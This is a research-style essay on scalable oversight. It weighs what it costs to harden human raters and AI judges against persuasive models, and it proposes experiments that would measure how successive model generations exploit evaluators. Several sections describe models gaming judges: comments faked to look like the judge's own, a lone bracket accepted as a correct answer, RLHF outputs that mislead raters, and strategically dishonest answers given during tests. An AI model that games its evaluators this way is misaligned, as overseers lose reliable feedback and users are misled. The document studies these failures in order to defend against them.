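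A developer loses no quality by stopping optimization at the point where pushing harder would lower true quality, as it eventually did in the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Stopping before that point gives up real improvement. If answer quality is normally distributed and ratings track it well, the best of 64 answers is on average 2.34 standard deviations better than a single answer, and the best of 16 is 1.77 better, so a developer who stops at 16 gives up about a quarter of the gain.

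### How little a judge needs to read

Rater hours would matter less if judges could reach each verdict by reading very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much they must read by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the transcript, for the honest debater to be able to win whatever the opponent does.

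The saving comes from a method called cross-examination. Suppose the disputed answer is the output of a calculation with $m$ elementary steps, each of which combines two earlier values. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step. The other, Bob, either accepts her calculation or points to one step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes $\log_2 m$ bits, then the claimed result of that step and its two inputs, which take three more:

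$$\mathrm{DQC}(f) \le \log_2 m + 3$$

If Alice was honest, every step Bob could name passes the check, but if she cheated, at least one step fails and Bob can name it. For a calculation with a million steps, the judge reads about 23 bits, and doubling its length adds one more bit.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a question of $n$ bits, a number of queries proportional to $\log n$ is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. Some of these problems would take an enormous amount of time to solve directly. They give the example of about 20 queries for a million-bit input, the fewest possible when the answer depends on every bit. The number can be higher because it depends on the size of the calculation that checks the debate. If that calculation takes a trillion steps, the formula gives about 43 queries.

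A million bits is about 20,000 words of plain text, which takes nearly an hour and a half to read. If a person had to settle only one disputed step instead of reading all of it, a developer could afford to give that step to a scarce expert or a large panel, and the savings from debate might cover the cost of hardening its judges.

The theorem assumes debaters of unlimited ability, who always find the faulty step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited ability, tests on real language models and questions about human values among the open problems. The steps in the proof are also logic gates, which anyone can check without error. A judge deciding whether a source supports a claim will sometimes be wrong, and a single mistake can decide the whole debate. The modified protocol from May 2025 tolerates such errors only when an argument rests on many judgments and can survive losing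 a few. A developer who wants that tolerance loses part of the saving.

### Where people no longer rate

Developers have also saved rater hours by using software to judge individual answers. In mathematics, the software compares an answer with the known solution, and in programming it runs the code against tests. Software can also check whether an answer follows a simple instruction. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of a request to describe the ocean entirely in lowercase, where a few lines of code can label the answers for free.

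For tasks without exact answers, Yang and colleagues describe rubrics, learned reward models and language-model judges that apply criteria people have set. They arrange the methods in five levels. At the lowest, people judge each output. At the second, human judgments are built into a reusable evaluator, and above that the reward no longer depends on human evaluation. Outsiders can't tell which level leading developers have reached. Lambert writes that nobody has published the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models.

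Creative writing, open-ended questions and long AI agent interactions still lack reliable automatic checks, because several outcomes may be acceptable and their value depends on context. Lambert says that people also now write many of the training prompts and work on tasks at the edge of what models can do. Automation has therefore taken over many of the cases where a rater could be sure of the answer, and the remaining cases are closer to those where a persuader can most easily sway the rater.

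If evaluators spent the same 83,000 hours writing 1,000 rubrics instead of judging 100,000 comparisons, each rubric would get 83 hours, enough for several experts to draft, attack and revise it. The model also can't persuade the experts if they finish before it writes anything. But any mistake they make affects every output the rubric scores, and the model can still learn to fool the AI judge that applies the rubric, as the solver did in the DeepMind experiments on mathematics.

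AI judges are cheaper than human ones. Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 verdicts from language models and 507 from people, and found that debate helped people correct their judgments but did not help weaker AI models. Elasky and colleagues did find a benefit for AI judges in three of five pairings, so the choice of judge and task matters. Still, a developer who replaces people with a cheap model to save hours may lose the improvement that made debate worth using.

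Some human judgment comes from users, who don't go through the screening and training meant to harden paid raters. Many applications show users two answers and record which one they pick. Developers may use these picks for training or only to compare models. Lambert reports that Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, reached revenue of about $100 million a year within roughly eight months of offering such comparisons to businesses.

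### Tightening while rivals do not

The competitive argument against hardening is that a safeguard has to become stricter as models improve, so a developer loses more by using it just when competition is strongest. In the earlier example, where the base rate doubles with each generation, the developer has to halve the number of draws each time to hold the bound on exploitation at 0.16%. The table adds the resulting loss in quality, under the same assumptions of normal variation and accurate ratings, and the bound for a rival who stays at 16 draws.

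| Base rate of manipulative outputs | Draws allowed | Average gain over a single draw (standard deviations) | Rival's bound at 16 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 16 | 1.77 | 0.16% |
| 0.02% | 8 | 1.42 | 0.32% |
| 0.04% | 4 | 1.03 | 0.64% |
| 0.08% | 2 | 0.56 | 1.3% |
| 0.16% | 1 | 0 | 2.6% |

The developer loses about a third of a standard deviation at the first halving and more than half of one at the last, while the rival keeps its full 1.77 standard deviations. In practice, some of the rival's advantage would be illusory, because ratings are not that accurate.

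Competition may then decide how strict the safeguard is. One suggestion for the modified debate protocol is to raise the error tolerance $\varepsilon$ until progress stalls, then ease off slightly, which sets $\varepsilon$ by what is competitive rather than what is safe. The participant who suggested this did not think it a great option, but expected developers to do the same with many safety settings that reduce capability. If a rival speeds up, the developer lowers $\varepsilon$, even though its judges have not become more reliable.

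One answer is that unreliable feedback also makes a worse product. Wen and colleagues' models won more approval without becoming more correct, and OpenAI had to withdraw a flattering version of GPT-4o. In the DeepMind experiments, a critic raised peak accuracy and made the judge harder to fool. Up to some point, then, the benefits of hardening outweigh its costs, and a developer would want it even without competitive pressure.

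This answer works best for faults that customers notice. In the last row of the table, up to 2.6% of the rival's answers may be manipulative, and by definition these win approval from the people they mislead. Customers may be misled as easily as raters were, so they could see the better quality of the other 97% and prefer the less careful product.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a market force that pushes the other way, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Rater hardening is unlikely to benefit from this, because few outsiders can see it. Lambert notes that developers normally keep their instructions to raters private and that nobody audits whether a trained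 model reflects them. Amodei's proposal to give independent evaluators employee-like access could make rater hardening more visible, provided the evaluators looked at rater data.

### What developers accepted in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

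Developers nevertheless slowed down later in the year. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the moment to a yellow flag in motor racing, when all drivers slow down and nobody may overtake, but noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, and Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow capability growth so that work on risks could catch up.

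On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision, and that both companies acknowledge the competitive cost of slowing down. According to *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026), Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow, and is reviewing its reinforcement-learning environments and pre-training data. Smaller research projects continue. The company will extend the delay if it finds the improvements insufficient in January.

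These decisions are evidence that leading developers will accept delays of weeks, about the length of one round of preference collection. They are weaker evidence about hardening, since the reports describe better security and alignment but don't mention raters. Commenters on StanislavKrym's post disagreed about how much Anthropic was giving up. One asked whether it had just finished a pre-training run and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that moving researchers away from capabilities was a real sacrifice. Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

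The second commenter also gave numbers to explain why a worried company might refuse to stop alone. Suppose its leaders think AI development has about an 80% chance of going well if they move fast, and about 60% if a rival does. By their estimate, stopping alone would lower the odds. A slowdown that binds every company would avoid that loss, which is the argument for shared rules.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own. A 60-day wait would be long enough for one six-week round of rating, which developers could use to measure how often the new model misleads evaluators. Every company covered by the rule would have to wait, so none would fall behind the others by doing the measurement.

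Competing companies may not be legally free to agree to slow down. UA.News' Chinese edition, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, explains that regulators could treat a joint slowdown as a cartel, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. The article also reports a financial motive for slowing. Because each new model costs more than the last, Semafor editor Reed Albergotti thinks investors would more easily see a path to profit if the race eased.

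In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also from 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) adds that the limits could rise as safeguards improve and human abilities grow. Such a rule could answer the pessimistic argument, because if models could advance only as fast as people's ability to oversee them, any gap that hardening closes would stay closed.

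The rule's effect depends largely on how it measures capability. OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Perplexity mostly reflects pre-training, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that the largest gains in persuasion came from later training, so a limit on perplexity alone could let models keep becoming more persuasive.

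## Experiments that could tell the two views apart

Researchers could settle much of the dispute by testing successive generations of models against evaluators protected by the same set of hardening measures, and recording the exploitation rate for each generation. The rate should climb back to its pre-hardening level if hardening only delays exploitation, and level off below that if the combined measures keep feedback reliable.

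The Elo formula shows what the two outcomes might look like. In this invented example, evaluators approve 40% of wrong outputs without hardening and 10% with it, and each new generation of models gains 100 Elo points on its evaluators.

| Model generation | Without hardening | If hardening only delays exploitation | If hardening holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 54% | 16% | 10% |
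| 3 | 68% | 26% | 10% |
| 4 | 79% | 38% | 10% |

If hardening only delays exploitation, the rate is almost back at 40% by the fourth generation, even though hardening still divides the odds of a mistake by six. A developer could find the measures worthwhile every time and still end up with unusable feedback. An experiment therefore needs some models trained without hardening, so that researchers can tell whether the measures have stopped working or the models have become too persuasive for them. It also needs several generations, because the two predictions differ by only six percentage points in the second generation but by 28 in the fourth.

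### Training four generations against one panel

The most direct experiment would train successive models on the judgments of real people. Researchers could take four generations of open models that one developer has already released and train two copies of each, one with ordinary raters and one with the full stack of hardening measures. Across generations, they would keep the same rules for screening and training raters, the length of answers, the number of draws the model gets, and the number of raters who must approve. They should recruit new raters for each generation, because returning raters would have learned from the previous round.

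The tasks need answers that the researchers know and the raters do not. Wen and colleagues' study is a good template. They sampled 250 questions per dataset, never showed an evaluator the same question twice, and did not say whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. Error rates rose for 71–90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people had not caused the result. But they list as a limitation that they did not compare evaluators of different ability, and an experiment on hardening would have to make that comparison.

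A lower false-positive rate may mean only that raters have become more suspicious. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes modelling human judges in debate experiments with signal detection theory, which separates skill from caution. If raters approve a share $H$ of right outputs and a share $F$ of wrong ones, their skill is

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Raters who approve 80% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones score 1.1. Suppose that after a warning they approve 60% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones. They now approve half as many wrong outputs, but their skill is still 1.1. If they had kept approving 80% of right outputs, it would have risen to 1.7.

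Two other effects could look like a failure of hardening. Stronger models get fewer questions wrong, and the ones they still get wrong are harder for raters too. Using one fixed set of difficult questions for all four generations would limit this problem. Recchia and colleagues argue that raters also lose an advantage when newer models learn facts that only the raters used to know. Researchers could ask raters for their own answer before showing them the model's, then analyse separately the questions that raters could not answer alone.

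This experiment would measure the disputed quantity with real people, but it could not show that a plateau continues past the strongest model in the series.

### How many judgments it takes

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two false-positive rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. Each group then needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

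judgments of wrong outputs. For 10% and 15%, this gives $7.85 \times 0.2175 / 0.0025$, or about 680. Four generations, each with and without hardening, make eight groups and about 5,500 judgments.

The real number would be higher. Raters who saw only wrong outputs would soon learn to reject everything, so half the outputs should be right, which doubles the total to 11,000. Verdicts by the same person are also correlated. If each rater judges 20 outputs and that correlation is 0.05, the total grows by a factor of $1 + 19 \times 0.05$, or 1.95, to about 21,000. At three minutes each and $50 an hour, that would cost about $54,000, or three times as much if the hardened groups used panels of five. Collecting the comparisons that train the eight models would cost extra.

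Wen and colleagues' 250 questions would be too few for this purpose. If a model got half of them wrong, each group would have 125 judgments, enough to reliably detect a rise from 10% to about 23% but not a smaller one.

A small study would often miss a rise, so failing to find one does not prove a plateau. To claim a plateau, researchers should state in advance the largest rise they would tolerate, then show that the data rule out a rise of that size. If the true rate stays at 10%, they can rule out a rise of five points with about 450 judgments of wrong outputs per group, so the same study could support either conclusion. They should compare the first generation with the last, because a rise of two points per generation would go undetected between adjacent generations but add up to six points over the series.

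Showing that the benefit of hardening is shrinking would take more data. Suppose the rate without hardening stays at 40% while the hardened rate rises from 10% to 15%. Detecting that the benefit fell from 30 points to 25 would take about 2,200 judgments in each of the four groups.

### Training stronger models against a frozen judge

Replacing the raters with a frozen AI judge makes it practical to repeat the experiment with many pairs of models and to vary the judge's ability separately from the capability gap. If the gap determines how far a model can exploit the judge, exploitation should deepen with each stronger model. If the judge's own ability determines it, exploitation should level off at a depth that depends on the judge.

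Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran a small version on school mathematics problems with 12 model-judge pairs. The table shows how often four of the judges accepted wrong answers from models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of right answers before training.

| Judge | 0.5B model, before training | 1.5B model, before training | 0.5B model, late in training | 1.5B model, late in training |
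|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 44.9% | 55.5% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama, 3B | 45.0% | 53.9% | 91% | 91% |
| Qwen, 3B | 26.5% | 35.9% | 86% | 78% |
| Qwen, 7B | 16.1% | 21.8% | 47% | 54% |

Before training, the larger model's wrong answers fooled every judge more often than the smaller model's did, as pessimists would expect. Late in training, the larger model had no consistent advantage. Across all 12 pairings, the depth of exploitation correlated more strongly with the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (−0.69) than with the judge's lead over the model (−0.30, with an interval that included zero). In one comparison Wang had planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead was exploited 3.5 times sooner.

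This is weak evidence for a plateau, and the plateau is too high to be useful, since even the best judge ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers. Wang also cautions that 12 pairings cannot formally separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the gap between judge and model. In 11 of them the judge was at least as large as the model, but the dispute is about models that have surpassed their judges. The one smaller judge accepted 99% of wrong answers late in training, which left almost no room for a larger gap to raise the rate.

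A better version would pair each of six models with each of six judges and repeat each pairing three times, for 108 training runs. Some models would be much stronger than their judges, and several pairings would have the same gap in strength but different judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* showed that a model can overtake its judge during training, but it used only one judge, at two strengths.

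Such a study would show how the gap affects AI judges. It could not show whether people have the same weaknesses.

### Repeating the word-limit experiment

The persuasion experiment in which a length and speed limit removed the models' lead over champion debaters would be easy to repeat with each new generation of models. If hardening only delays exploitation, the limited models should become more persuasive with each generation. If the limit holds, their persuasiveness should stay level even as unrestricted models improve.

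Researchers could avoid hiring the debaters again by including the same old model, under the same limit, in every round and measuring newer models against it. An open model would suit this best, because developers withdraw hosted models. Without a fixed reference, researchers could mistake a change in the listeners, such as growing wariness of AI, for a change in the models.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran 1,396 conversations with the limited models and estimated the difference between these models and the coached debaters to within about 1.7 points. A repeat of that size would reliably detect a gain of about 2.4 points. Detecting a gain of one point would take more than five times as many conversations. They paid listeners about £12 an hour, and conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, so the listeners' time for another 1,400 conversations would cost around £4,000.

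The repeat should change the original design by using four groups, with a word limit, a delay, both or neither, to show which one matters. The software should also cut messages off at the limit instead of relying on the prompt to keep them short. Some topics should be questions with right answers, with pay for answering correctly, so that the experiment also measures how often short messages mislead.

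Even then, these models would only be following a prompt to persuade, so the experiment can't show what a model would learn to do with 50 words after training against raters who read only 50.

### Counting manipulative outputs before selection

The calculation for stacked limits depends on the base rate of manipulative outputs and on how many of them fool every rater at once. Researchers could measure both without training a model. They would sample answers from each generation's model before any selection, use an answer key to remove the correct ones, and have five people independently judge each wrong answer.

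Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give a reason to think that such counts predict what happens in training. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters against AI judges, some of which accept a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Before training, they multiplied how often the model produced each trick by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the model came to exploit a flaw, it first exploited the trick with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first trick in only six of the 12.

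A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether models would exploit it. On hard problems, models exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. Developers who check a hardened panel only by its accuracy on ordinary answers could likewise misjudge how exploitable it is.

These tricks were rare in the original model, at 19 in 174,760 answers. Lyu and colleagues planted them in its training examples because models without planted tricks showed no exploitation within 300 steps. In the main runs, exploitation took hold only after the model had earned at least 234 rewards for a trick. At the natural rate, a run of that size would need more than 8,000 steps to earn that many, unless the rate rose during training. This supports the idea that the rarity of tricks and limited optimization together protect against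 exploitation.

However, the product predicted only the first flaw that a model exploited. In three of the four runs of one test, a second trick that the judge accepted more often had replaced the first by the end of training.

Counting rare errors would take more outputs than counting common ones. Telling a base rate of 0.01% from one of 0.02% would take about 235,000 outputs per model. If a tenth of these were wrong, each rater would have to judge 23,500 wrong answers, or the researchers would have to divide the work among many people. Measuring how much raters' errors overlap would take less data. To tell whether 5% or 10% of misleading answers fool all five raters, researchers would need about 430 such answers per generation.

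*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) measured a similar overlap among AI judges, but for right answers that they rejected. Of the right answers that one judge rejected, most of the other judges also rejected 61–88%, compared with 16–36% of those the first judge accepted. A study of exploitation would have to measure the overlap among human judges for wrong answers that they accept.

If either quantity rises from one generation to the next, its growth shows how fast a developer would have to tighten the cap on selection. The counts would not capture any rise during training.

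### Where the stand-ins fall short

None of these experiments can test a persuader stronger than the best existing models, but researchers can widen the capability gap by having students and laypeople judge the same outputs as experts. If exploitation rises steeply as the judges' expertise falls, a stronger model would probably have a similar effect on experts. This comparison would still not reveal a method of persuasion that no current model can use.

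A weak AI model could also stand in for the person while a stronger one trains to steer it. The stronger model would probably find inputs that work only on machines. In the Google DeepMind experiments, the solver learned to insert comments that looked as if the judge had written them, and 60% of the way through training almost all of its answers contained them. A person would be unlikely to be fooled by these comments, or to accept a single bracket as the answer to a mathematics problem.

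AI judges can also rank work in nearly the opposite order to people. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but a Qwen model acting as judge gave them an Elo score of 310 for overall usefulness, against 2,490 for reviews by GPT-5.2. Using a stronger AI judge as the source of truth does not solve the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a model that did well on a benchmark by restating the user's request with added requirements that its own answer met.

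Researchers can check an AI judge against people before relying on it as a stand-in for them. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compared the verdicts of 19 students and three AI raters on answers to the same 40 mathematics questions. A frozen-judge study could have people judge the answers that fooled its judge. The share that also fooled people would show how much of the result carries over to them.

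Questions with an answer key pose a different problem, because developers need human judgment most where no key exists. The DeepMind researchers warn that without an objective truth to check against, judges may find it much harder to tell persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones. Some questions have no answer yet but will later, such as how an experiment will turn out. Raters could judge a model's predictions now, and researchers could score the raters when the results arrive.

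Models may also behave differently in a test. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studied models that respond to harmful requests with answers that only look dangerous. Larger models seemed to do this more often within one group of four, although the paper found no evidence that preference training increased it. A model that held back manipulative answers during a base-rate measurement would make the bound look safer than it is. The panel experiment is less exposed to this problem because it rewards models for whatever wins approval.

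Instructing a model to deceive would be simpler than waiting for deception to emerge in training, but the results might not carry over to deception that emerges that way. A detector that had scored 99.3% on a model with a deliberately planted flaw (50% is chance) did little better than chance when Wen and colleagues tried it on their model, which had learned to mislead people through ordinary RLHF.

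The most informative experiments would also produce dangerous material. A model that had learned to get past a hardened panel would be a capable manipulator, and the records would show what works on people. Hackenburg and colleagues had approval from a university ethics committee and from a review board at the UK AI Security Institute. They published 24 example conversations and withheld the rest, partly because others could use transcripts labelled by persuasive effect to train persuasive models. Outside researchers therefore can't fully check the work. Researchers running a panel experiment would need to place similar restrictions on the trained models and tell participants afterwards which answers were false.

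### Who is asking for this work

UK AISI's research agenda describes a very similar setting, in which developers train a model on the verdicts of human raters who know less than it does. The quality of the model's outputs could in principle be established, and weaker AI systems may help the raters. The agenda invites studies of whether it helps to weight verdicts by confidence, pool them, let raters discuss them or give raters more time. It also invites experiments with people on whether small changes to an input can produce large changes in an oversight procedure's output.

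Interest extends beyond one institute. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the May 2025 proposal for a debate that tolerates human mistakes, notes that Anthropic's research agenda and UK AISI's own sketch of a debate safety case both treat systematic human error as a weak point. The DeepMind researchers list tasks without automatic checks as an important next step.

The studies on UK AISI's list would help a developer choose which measures to combine, but they would not test whether a measure still works after a stronger model has trained against it. Researchers who run the studies could check this later with modest extra effort if they published their rating rules and kept their test questions private. They could then run the same test on the next generation of models, which would not have seen the questions.
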